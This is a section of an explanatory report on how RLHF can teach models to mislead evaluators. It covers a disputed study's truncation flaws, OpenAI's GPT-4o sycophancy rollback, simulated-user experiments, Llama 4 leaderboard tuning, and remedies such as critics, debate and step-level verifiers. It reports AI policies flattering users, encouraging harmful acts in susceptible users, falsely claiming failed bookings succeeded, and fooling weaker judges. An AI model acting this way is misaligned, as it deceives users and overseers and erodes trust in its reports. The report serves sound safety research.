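### What the reward model and the policy could see

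The re-examination began as an attempt to extend the work to feedback from AI systems. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) reran the question-answering experiment with the original code and the general reward model. As in the original experiment, the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly.

They also noticed that the trained policy chose the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The starting model released with the code already chose B in 88.5% of cases. A policy that always picks one letter is right only when the correct option has that letter, so its correct and incorrect answers come from the same process.

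A possible explanation is that the code cut each passage to fit a limit of 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, so the policy received only the beginning. Llama 2 can take in 4,096 tokens. When Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to settle the question, it answered no in about 86–88% of cases.

This leaves almost no room for correctness to improve. If the policy can work out the answer in 12% of cases and has to guess in the rest, its best expected accuracy is 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.5, or 56%, and it started at about 52%. RLHF was therefore almost certain to barely increase correctness on the questions, whatever the reward.

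The reward models scored the question, the options and the policy's argument without the passage, so they could not distinguish an invented quotation from a real one. An appendix to the original paper lists these inputs without the passage, but a reader could easily take that for shorthand, since the same list also omits the passage from the policy's inputs. The paper doesn't mention the shortened passages, and it describes its method as a standard RLHF pipeline.

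In the programming task, the training code cut off between 30% and 35% of the problem descriptions and limited the policy's programs to 384 tokens. Lower reward for programs over the limit encourages dense code, which could explain some of the loss of readability. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat this part of the training. In the December 2025 version of their analysis, they wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect on programs.

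### The repaired experiment

Chandna and colleagues then gave the policy and the general reward model the full passage. This required a model that accepts longer inputs, so they replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which has 8 billion parameters. They also told the policy to reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's instructions. After these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased.

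Part of the gain may come from the policy learning to finish its answers. In some early responses, its reasoning used up the length limit before it gave an answer, and the published training curve starts at 36%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. But 72% accuracy is far above chance, so the policy was using the passages.

Another run kept the new model and instructions but went back to the shortened passages and no longer showed the reward model the passage. Accuracy stayed near 50% while the reward rose. Chandna and colleagues define reward hacking as reward rising while accuracy falls, so this run does not meet their definition.

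The result weakens their claim that the missing text caused all the reward hacking in the original simulation, because the text is also missing here and accuracy does not fall. The newer model or the new instructions must also have made a difference, but they didn't test the two separately. Each run took about three days on eight large graphics processors.

The definition also leaves out the behaviour seen in the human study, where approval rose while correctness stayed about the same. A reward that rises while accuracy stays near 50% means the policy was earning more for something other than being right, possibly for more persuasive arguments. The re-examination had no human evaluators, so it could not show whether those arguments would have fooled people.

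For the same reason, the improvement to 72% doesn't show that the remaining wrong answers became easier to spot. Suppose they became as convincing as in the original experiment, with evaluators approving 70% of them instead of 47%. Before training, 51% of answers are wrong, so evaluators mistakenly approve about 24% of all answers. After training, 28% are wrong, so they mistakenly approve about 20%. Evaluators would be misled less often overall, even though each wrong answer had become much harder to catch.

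### The authors' reply

Wen and colleagues replied in the version of the analysis posted in December 2025, defending the experiment as a "model organism", a system built to exhibit a problem so that researchers can study it. They argued that flaws in the reward are part of such a system's design. They had not prompted the policies to deceive, fine-tuned them on deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded deception. They also argued that the effect on people still counts as unintended because the rewards' flaws differed enough from the evaluators' weaknesses.

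They argued that the setup was realistic because popular training software commonly shortens inputs, and many smaller companies can't afford long ones, though the largest developers can. They also said they had deliberately withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate raters who don't have time to check a long article against every answer. Earlier research on human oversight had also used judges who could not see the text.

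Chandna and colleagues object that the judges in the earlier research had help that the reward model lacked. Some judges watched two sides argue, and a tool marked which quotations really came from the passage. Without either, the reward model could score an argument only by how it sounded.

The study's figures give the reply some support. Evaluators who had the passage and three minutes misjudged about 42% of the starting model's answers, where guessing would give 50%, so a judge without the text doesn't greatly exaggerate the limits of a hurried rater on this task. But even a small advantage over guessing matters in training, because optimisation amplifies any consistent preference. If some raters check the passage, a reward model that can also read it can learn to score supported answers higher, while one without the passage can't learn this from any number of labels.

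The argument about hurried raters also doesn't apply to the policy's shortened passages, because a rater's lack of time doesn't prevent the policy from reading them in full. When the policy can't find out which option is right, it can't rely on being right to earn reward, even under a perfect judge.

| Experiment | Text given to the policy | Text given to the reward model | Accuracy as the reward rose |
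|---|---|---|---|
| Original setup, rerun | Beginning only | None | Fell slightly |
| Newer model and instructions | Beginning only | None | Stayed near 50% |
| Repaired setup | Full passage | Full passage | Rose from 49% to 72% |
| Not run | Full passage | None | Unknown |

The untested combination in the last row best fits the reply, since developers worry most about a capable policy whose raters can't check its work. Such a policy would be able to produce the right answer, and the outcome would depend on whether true answers are easier to argue for than false ones.

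### What remains of the result

The measurements of human judgement still stand. The re-examination doesn't dispute that people approved the trained policies' wrong outputs much more often than the starting model's. This is informative because a policy that exploits a reward model often produces text that people find plainly bad, like the tornado answer to the sponge riddle. Here, the arguments that scored well with a reward model that lacked the passage also convinced people who had the passage but little time to use it.

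The experiment does not show that RLHF has this effect when the policy and the reward model both have the information they need, and its figures do not estimate how large the effect would be in a commercial system. Chandna and colleagues consider the risk plausible and accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. They point to production systems trained on users' feedback, which the next section covers. They question how far ordinary training on raters' judgements produces misleading behaviour.

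The criticism applies less to the programming result. About two thirds of the problem descriptions were complete, and the reward was based on evaluators' observed behavior. A reward for passing two easy tests will produce programs that pass easy tests, including those an evaluator writes. This is how one would expect a shared shortcut to work in training. But the researchers wrote that reward by hand, so the experiment doesn't show that a reward model trained on programmers' verdicts would have learned the same shortcut.

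The evaluators also judged one output at a time, while most RLHF raters compare two. Someone who sees arguments for both options may notice that one is wrong. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that raters may be harder to fool when they give other forms of feedback, and that results might differ for people with more or less skill.

### Later experiments

As of October 2026, no one seems to have repeated the human study. The nearest later experiment uses a weaker AI judge instead of people. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a policy based on Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve competition-style mathematics problems. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read each solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The reward was the share of favourable votes. The researchers used the true answers only for measurement.

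The judge saw each problem and the policy's written solution, but not its private reasoning, and could solve only about 67% of the problems itself. The policy's accuracy started slightly below that and peaked at about 73%, compared with 77% for a policy rewarded for correct answers. Accuracy then fell while the reward kept rising, and the judge's verdicts became a poorer guide to which answers were right. Training against a judge of limited ability helped at first and later did harm, as in the earlier worked example, where removing visible errors raised accuracy before polished errors lowered it. The experiment avoids the faults in the question-answering study, since the policy could learn to find the right answers and the judge saw the whole problem. It can't show whether the solutions that fooled the judge would have fooled people. Kenton and colleagues ran it mainly as a baseline for a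 possible remedy.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured misleading language before and after RLHF. Evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80% of the trained model's responses, a 48% increase. In a test about marketplaces, all four kinds of misleading language it measured became more common. In a test of political neutrality, weasel words rose by 9.8% and empty rhetoric by 6.1%. The smallest increase, 4.1%, was in paltering, which means misleading people with statements that are literally true. This resembles the pattern in the human study, but satisfaction ratings don't show whether evaluators believed anything false.

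Another paper raises doubts about relying on a single training run. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model 20 times with the same recipe on an arithmetic puzzle. The reward depended only on whether the solution was correct. The trained models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles. Depending on the run, they admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures and falsely claimed success in 9% to 28% of them.

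Very small differences could change this behaviour. In one test, the researchers resumed training from the same half-trained model ten times, changing only the randomness in its later samples. By the end, the models admitted failure in 11% to 88% of cases, depending on the copy. This was the widest spread in eight such tests. The main experiments used models with 1.5 billion parameters and no KL penalty, so commercial systems may be steadier.

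The original human study evaluated one trained policy for each reward, including the reward for true correctness. If a policy's behaviour when it is wrong varies this much between runs, the difference between two policies could be partly due to luck. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because the false positive rate rose in all three settings. It could more easily explain the difference from the control, or the result of the repaired experiment, which used a single setting.

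### One round with a fixed reward

All the policies in the dispute trained for one round against a fixed reward. Nobody collected new labels on their outputs or retrained a reward model, so neither the original experiment nor the re-examination tests the loop described in this report. No published study seems to have run several rounds with human raters on tasks with known answers.

The evaluators' verdicts suggest what might have happened if developers had used them as labels for a new reward model, this time one that could read the passage. With the general reward, evaluators approved correct answers only about 4 points more often than wrong ones, so an argument's style could easily have mattered more than its correctness in the new labels. With the task-specific reward, they approved wrong answers about 17 points more often, so a reward model that learned those verdicts accurately would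 score wrong answers higher.

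## When user approval becomes a training signal

A developer hires and instructs raters. Once a model is in use, its users also judge it by clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which costs the developer nothing. Training on these clicks gives users the raters' role, but under very different conditions.

### How users differ from raters

A developer asks raters for a verdict on every pair of answers, whereas users decide whether to click. Suppose 1,000 users get the explanation that wrongly gives the number of electors as 270, and 50 of them notice the mistake. If 20% of those 50 click thumbs-down and 4% of the others click thumbs-up, the answer gets 10 complaints and 38 approvals. The users who noticed the mistake are heavily over-represented among those who clicked, which helps, but 79% of the clicks are still approvals.

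Users also get no instructions, so a thumbs-up can mean that an answer was correct, useful, funny or welcome. They have no duty to check the answer, and they often have a stake in what it says because it concerns their own essay, plan or opinion. A rater has no such stake in a stranger's business plan. The laboratory studies described earlier suggest that even raters favour agreeable answers, and users have more reason to.

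Users have the advantage of knowing what they needed, and they may later find out whether the advice worked. But they usually rate a response within moments of reading it, before any consequences appear.

A thumbs-up also labels only one answer, while the Bradley–Terry loss requires a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt. Developers can instead use a method such as Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which trains a policy directly on answers marked good or bad.

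### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May, described the training and review in more detail.

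According to the second statement, OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

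Invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, and the user signal scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the candid answer leads by 0.7 points. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer leads by 0.2, and at β = 0.1 the ideal policy multiplies its odds against the candid answer by about seven. The primary signal is still as accurate, but its weight is now too small to keep the candid answer ahead. Neither statement gives the real weights.

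Before release, OpenAI tested the update on fixed sets of prompts, and the results generally looked good. It also ran A/B tests, which give a small number of users the new model and track their clicks, preferences and usage. Those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its changed tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation that tracked it. It chose to launch because users had responded well, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

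The A/B tests were poorly suited to detecting the problem because they measured the same kind of approval that training had rewarded. Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation project had the same weakness.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

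OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. In its first statement, OpenAI also said it would revise how it uses feedback to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That might discourage flattery that users later regret, but long-term satisfaction is still a form of approval, and users who never discover an error will stay satisfied.

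OpenAI did not claim to have isolated the cause. In neither statement does it report a comparison with a version of the update without the thumbs signal, and in the second it says that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases. It is also unclear how new the use of thumbs feedback was. OpenAI describes this feedback in the first statement as an ordinary part of how it teaches its models, but says in the second that the update introduced an additional signal based on it.

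Outside accounts sometimes go further than OpenAI's. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode uses a definition of sycophancy that includes a cause, which is that the model exploits evaluators' quirks instead of improving its responses. This is a reasonable inference about GPT-4o, but OpenAI's evidence supports only the claim that user feedback probably contributed.

OpenAI changed the components of the reward, and its evaluation did not detect the effect. The statements don't describe repeated rounds of retraining on the model's new answers, so the episode is not evidence that a mistake grows from one reward model to the next.

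### Flattery and undetected errors

Flattery and polished errors both earn approval that the answer doesn't deserve. But people can recognise flattery and still enjoy it, whereas a polished error earns approval only if the reader misses it. Giving people more time and a reference source helps them find false claims, but may not make praise less pleasant. The two overlap when a policy confirms a user's false belief.

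The difference also affects how quickly developers notice a problem. OpenAI recognised the GPT-4o problem within days, partly because the behaviour was easy to see. If the update had instead made wrong medical doses sound more convincing, users would have had little reason to complain.

### Training on simulated users

Five months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) tested this kind of training in simulation. The policy was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained model. In each iteration, it talked to users played by a language model, usually the same Llama model. The researchers labelled especially well-rated conversations as thumbs-up and especially badly rated ones as thumbs-down, updated the policy with KTO, and repeated the process. The procedure has no separate reward model, but otherwise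 follows the retraining loop.

The researchers built four environments in which bad behaviour could earn good ratings.

| Environment | Situation | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A user wants support for something harmful, such as drug use | To encourage it |
| Booking assistance | A booking tool fails where the user can't see it | To claim success, talk the user out of booking, or carry on as if nothing had failed |
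| Advice on actions | A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | A question reveals the user's opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Therapy talk and political questions involve flattery or validation, which the user can see. The booking environment is closer to a polished error, because a user who can't see the failed tool call can't tell that the confirmation is false. Lang and colleagues analysed a similar problem with hidden error messages.

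The policy learned these behaviours within a few iterations, although its safety training had discouraged many of them. Harmful behaviour also increased when the researchers trained Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

In these runs, every simulated user rewarded the bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues considered this least realistic for therapy talk, so they also created a mixed population for that setting. Some users' descriptions implied that they were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, and only these users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when they made up 2% of the population, the policy learned to give them harmful encouragement while treating the vast majority of the others appropriately. This happened even when the policy was not told outright that a user was gullible.

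The other 98% can't outvote the susceptible users because the policy can give different people different answers. Suppose susceptible users rate harmful encouragement 1 point above good advice, and everyone else rates it 1 point below. If the policy can't tell the groups apart, encouragement averages 0.96 points below good advice and becomes rarer. If the conversation reveals which group a user belongs to, the ideal policy optimises for each group separately. At β = 0.1, it multiplies the odds of encouragement by about 22,000 for susceptible users, whatever their share of the population. KTO uses a different loss, but the same reasoning applies.

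Hired raters offer some protection because the policy usually knows nothing about the person who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that are common among raters. Williams and colleagues point out that this protection weakens when raters judge their own conversations, as they did for Anthropic's 2022 assistant.

### What the remedies did

Williams and colleagues first mixed ordinary safety data into every iteration. Even when this data made up three quarters of the training set, it barely reduced the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. It did improve the policy's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, which made the policy look safer than it was. Those tests were already poor at detecting the harm, since the trained policy scored about the same as the original model when 2% of users were susceptible.

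They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. They tried a general instruction, a list of written principles and a five-point harm scale, and in another version they used the removed conversations as negative examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In therapy conversations and political questions, the filter detected most of the bad behaviour, but the policy could still learn it from borderline conversations that passed.

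In the booking environment, filtering stopped the policy from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The policy learned instead to discourage users from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Users still gave bad ratings when they were told about an error, so the policy still gained by not mentioning one.

These experiments show what can happen if some users reward harmful answers, but they don't measure how many real users do. The researchers designed the simulated feedback to be exploitable, and they describe the advice environment as unrealistic. GPT-4o-mini also produced most of the harm measurements. The researchers cited the study by Wen and colleagues as supporting evidence from real people, but faults later found in that study's training code weaken this support. An experiment with real users would have been expensive and,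 for conversations about drug use or violence, hard to justify ethically.

### Llama 4 and the public leaderboard

User approval can also influence a model's development without being used to train a reward model. Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena and now Arena, uses the Bradley–Terry model to turn its users' votes into a ranking. Developers advertise their rankings and can use them to decide which version of a model to release.

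In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and promoted the Arena leaderboard result of an "experimental chat version". The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that this version ranked second. Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised to optimise for human preference. Arena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, in which the model's answers were long and heavily formatted, with many emoticons. The standard release ranked 32nd when Arena tested it.

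The drop from 2nd to 32nd shows how far tuning can raise approval, but not that the experimental version was less accurate, since both rankings are based on votes. The Decoder also cautioned that the score differences between models were often marginal. The experimental version's fall to fifth place when Arena adjusted for length and formatting is better evidence that style mattered.

Meta's head of generative AI denied a separate allegation that the company had trained on test sets. In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder, he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

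### The dispute over private testing

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 variants that Meta tested privately on the leaderboard before releasing Llama 4. Meta did not have to publish all the variants' scores. The researchers argued that private testing with optional publication inflates rankings. Several of them worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. A developer that tests many variants and releases the best is doing best-of-n selection on whole models, with user votes as the score.

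To measure the effect, they submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was noise. That is correct, but noise alone can create a winner's curse, in which the highest of several scores tends to be too high. If the intervals of roughly ±20 points are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 10 points. The higher score of two identical copies would then be about 6 points too high on average, and the highest of 27 would be about 20 points too high.

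Arena put the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and noted that it disappears as new votes come in. Arena also objected that a simulation in the paper used an arbitrary spread of scores. The paper is inconsistent about the simulated gain, giving about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 for 20 variants in another.

Fresh votes remove the part of the advantage that comes from luck, but not the part that comes from real differences in appeal. Singh and colleagues also submitted two different variants of a larger model, both strong candidates for release, which scored 1059 and 1097. Choosing the higher-scoring one was a good decision if users preferred it for its accuracy, but its advantage would last just as long if they preferred it for its tone. Arena argued that any substantial gain must come from "substantial model improvements", which is true only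 if improvement means whatever users prefer.

In a training experiment from the same paper, increasing the share of leaderboard data in fine-tuning from 0% to 70% raised a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of prompts resembling those on the leaderboard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The benefits on other tasks were limited. Arena objected that the result doesn't measure gains with real voters, because ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as judge.

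The software developer Simon Willison thought Arena's response missed the main point. If developers can test dozens of models and publish only the best score, the leaderboard rewards gaming, and the public never learns how the others did.

### How the rankings have changed

Arena's main correction for style adds terms to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B + γ × (style of A − style of B)).

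Here s is a model's score, style is a measured feature such as length, and γ is fitted from the votes. If users choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, the style term is about 0.41 and neither model's score changes. When Arena introduced the method in 2024, GPT-4o-mini fell below most leading models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose substantially. Arena later added emoji and emotional tone to the features. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival ranking that controls for length, formatting and loading time.

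These corrections work only for features that someone has thought to measure. If an invented statistic convinces voters, correcting for length or emoji leaves its effect in the model's score.

According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena has also removed votes from users with anomalous voting patterns since September 2025, and has marked the scores of privately tested models as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. In November 2025 it added a ranking based on expert-level prompts, which are about 5.5% of the total. Harder prompts separate models more sharply, but voters still may not know the right answer.

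The rules for private testing have changed less. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* requires developers who list a model before its public release to confirm in writing that the public version will be identical. This addresses the confusion over Llama 4. Developers can still test several variants privately and choose among them, and Arena shares conversation data from those tests to help them improve their models. Singh and colleagues had recommended limiting the number of private variants, for example to three at a time, and publishing every score.

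In June 2026, Arena launched a ranking of agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) based partly on users' behaviour, such as whether they download a file or ask for another attempt. An index added in October tracks failures including unauthorised actions and "deceptive completion". Behavioural measures can mislead too. The ranking's steerability score originally counted how often a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to score, and one that was right the first time got no credit. Arena changed the calculation in September 2026.

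## Keeping raters' mistakes out of the loop

Restarts, decisions about which old data to keep and foresighted policy optimisation can't correct a mistake that raters share, because all three use the raters' judgement as the standard. Correcting it requires better judgements or a standard that doesn't depend on the raters.

### Critiques that point out errors

A rater who reads a polished answer may not know where to look for a mistake. Developers can have a second model, the critic, list possible problems for the rater to check. This works only if checking a suspected error is easier than finding one.

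*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) tested this on summaries. People wrote deliberately misleading summaries and recorded the flaw in each. Other people then searched the summaries for problems, some with the help of eight model-written critiques. They found the recorded flaw 27% of the time without critiques and 45% of the time with them (both ±5 points).

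That difference could reverse the drift towards polished errors. In the earlier model of raters, 70% of those who miss a mistake choose the polished answer. If 27% notice the mistake, 51.1% of all raters choose wrongly, and polished errors spread. If 45% notice it, 38.5% do, and polished errors become rarer. Real comparisons may differ, because these people had been told to search for flaws, not to choose between two answers.

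The critiques also led people to report more invalid problems, up from roughly 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. The writers of the misleading summaries judged a similar share of the reported problems to be valid, 71% with critiques and 73% without, but people with critiques reported more problems overall.

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, explained each bug, and then ranked critiques of the altered code. Because they knew about the bug, they could check the critiques against it. CriticGPT caught substantially more inserted bugs than contractors reviewing code without help. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

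CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. Critiques with more claims caught more bugs but contained more of these false alarms. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's comments produced critiques about as complete as the model's, with fewer invented bugs.

In another test, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called flawless. When it flagged a problem, a second person read the critique and agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a replication without critiques, second raters lowered the ratings of supposedly flawless answers by that much only 6% of the time. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the benefit of critiques, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, and invented problems may have persuaded some reviewers.

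McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may remove some human biases but introduce new ones, and that consistent new biases could make RLHF worse. If a critic regularly misses one kind of bug and raters rely on it, nobody looks for that bug. Contractors often deleted the critic's comments but less often added problems it had missed, so using contractors and a critic together protects better against problems the critic makes up than against those it misses. Saunders and colleagues also found signs that even large models can recognise some flawed answers without explaining what is wrong with them.

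### Debate between models

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a stronger way to help raters. Two models argue for opposing answers, and a judge picks the winner. Each side gains by exposing the other's mistakes, and they hoped a true claim would be easier to defend than a false one.

In early experiments on QuALITY, the reading-comprehension questions from the disputed human study, short debates did not help judges. Later debates helped judges more than a single adviser did when only the debaters could read the passage. The advantage weakened when judges could read it too, so part of the benefit probably came from debaters quoting text the judges hadn't seen.

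*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about little-known science and technology. Participants chose between two statements, read one debate and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. It did not improve when a single adviser argued for one answer (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

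Based on the percentages, about 92 people appear to have judged the main debates, which gives the final figure a standard error of about 5 points. The improvement is statistically significant, but the judges were still not clearly better than random guessing. Weighted voting among several judges did better, reaching 65.3%. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 went from 85.3% to 78.9%, a fall that could be due to chance.

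Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps an AI judge. One model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In three of five model pairings, adding the critic lowered the judge's false positive rate by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, compared with hearing only the solver. The judge did not reject correct solutions noticeably more often.

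The other two pairings showed no gain. In both, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judge also checked the work far less often after receiving a critique, and instead relied on a summary of the critic's objection. In the successful pairings, a single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference.

Debate also rewards models for learning whatever persuades the judge. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, generated debates about detective stories with known culprits. They rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a weakness in human judgement, for instance by adding jargon, length or a logical fallacy. Across 369 participants, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2) towards the rewritten side, whether or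 not that side was right.

The researchers kept only rewrites that had changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so the effect is larger than typical rhetoric would produce. Training would similarly select for effective rhetoric. A defender of debate could reply that both sides would learn the same tricks, which might cancel out. The experiment doesn't test this because only one side used them at a time.

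Kenton and colleagues used debate during training. In the baseline described earlier, a policy learned to fool a weaker AI judge with wrong mathematical solutions. They added a critic that earned reward when the judge rejected a solution, and trained one model to both write and criticize solutions. The judge's verdicts then stayed close to their initial accuracy for much longer. Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 74.7%, about 2 points higher than without the critic.

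Peak accuracy rose by only 2 points, but accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued. This stability matters more than the higher peak because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked.

Debate also led to reward hacking in early runs. The critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, presumably including many with correct solutions, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues expect debate to keep working better than reward-model retraining as policies improve, because the policy itself supplies the criticism, but they did not compare the two.

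### Experts, sources and single steps

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) argues that some of the errors that training builds into AI systems come from the limits of human thinking under time pressure. Developers can respond by hiring experts, giving them more time and letting them consult sources. For the simulated robot hand, raters only needed better visual information.

Experienced raters who have time to check can still miss mistakes. The contractors in the CriticGPT project had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per review. They could run the code and consult manuals, but still caught far fewer inserted bugs than the critic model. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the contractors' short reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular libraries and to the difficulty of the bugs.

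Developers can also ask experts to mark the first wrong step in each answer instead of choosing between two answers. Polish elsewhere in the answer then can't outweigh the error, and if two answers contain the same mistake, the expert marks it in both.

Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *OPV*, used labels of this kind to train a verifier for mathematics. The verifier is a language model with 32 billion parameters that reads a solution and either names the first wrong step or reports that there is none. Reasoning models write long working with many false starts, so another model first condenses each solution into the steps that lead to its answer. The researchers then repeated a cycle:

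1. The current verifier checks each unlabelled solution several times. Its consistency is the share of checks that give the most common verdict. If three of eight checks blame step 4, three find no error and two blame step 6, the consistency is 3/8.
2. The researchers choose solutions for experts to label. About 80% are those with the lowest consistency. The other 20% are solutions on which the verifier's checks mostly agree, in case it is confidently wrong.
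3. Three experts, each with a reference solution, mark the first wrong step and explain the error. A label counts only if all three find the solution correct, or if at least two of them place an error within the same two-step window.
4. The researchers retrain the verifier on checks whose verdicts match the experts' labels.

They also used reinforcement learning. The verifier gets a reward of −1 if it misjudges whether a solution contains an error. Otherwise its reward is

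λ^|predicted step − true step|,

where λ is between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.5, an invented value, naming the right step earns 1, and missing it by two steps earns 0.25. This gives the verifier partial credit for coming close.

The researchers tested successive versions of the verifier on 2,202 solutions without showing it the standard answers. It correctly classified 69.8% of the solutions as sound or faulty after the first stage, 77.6% after the second and 83.1% at the end. The model they started from scored 69.4%, so the first stage barely helped. Later versions had more labelled data, and the last stage added reinforcement learning, so the results don't show how much choosing uncertain cases contributed.

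The experts worked from reference solutions, which exist only for problems that somebody has already solved. The verifier's results without standard answers partly address this limitation, since they suggest that it can apply what it learned to problems supplied without a solution. The agreement rule also discards solutions in which only one expert finds an error, and sometimes that expert may be right.

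Another experiment tested the verifier under light optimisation. A policy wrote up to 64 solutions to each problem from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. Choosing the solution the verifier approved most often worked better than a majority vote among the policy's answers, but the advantage shrank as the number of solutions grew. A winner's curse could explain this. Weighting the votes by the verifier's approval worked best, reaching 73.3%, 6.7 points above a plain majority vote.

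### Correcting demonstrations

*Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) instead uses comparisons to revise demonstrations, the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning. The model writes an alternative to a demonstration, and a rater compares the two. If the rater prefers the alternative, it replaces the demonstration. The researchers then fine-tune the model again on the revised set.

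One study simulated unreliable supervision with small language models and with people working under time limits. Fine-tuning on flawed demonstrations still helped somewhat, but DPO on unreliable comparisons added no further improvement. Revising the demonstrations worked better than DPO in mathematics, programming and safe instruction-following.

A rater's mistake does less damage here because it changes one example, whereas a reward model can generalise the mistake and optimisation then amplifies it. In the worked example with three kinds of answer, suppose every demonstration is compared with one alternative per round and the model reproduces its training data exactly. After four rounds, 73% of answers are correct and 27% are polished errors, whereas RLHF with a moving reference gives about 50% of each.

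The drift is slower but in the same direction. Raters who prefer polished errors will still replace correct demonstrations with them, and in this example polished errors eventually take over. Developers can reduce the damage by stopping early or by having experts check the replacements, which people can read, unlike a reward model's parameters.

### Tests and AI judges in place of raters

On tasks with checkable answers, developers can leave raters out of the reward. They can reward a program for passing its tests, for example, so a confident tone doesn't affect the reward. This removes errors of human judgement but leaves any error the tests don't cover, as with the earlier reward for passing two easy programming tests.

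Checking only the final answer has the same weakness. Wu and colleagues ran their verifier on about 674,000 mathematical solutions from a public training set that had been filtered only by final answer, and it flagged 53,700 as faulty. People examined 50 of the flagged solutions and confirmed a problem in 44, which suggests that about 7% of the full set contains bad reasoning. Training on those solutions teaches a model that such reasoning is acceptable.

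Automatic tests are easier to repair than human labels. A developer who finds a gap can add a test and run it on every stored answer, while correcting old labels means paying people to judge the answers again.

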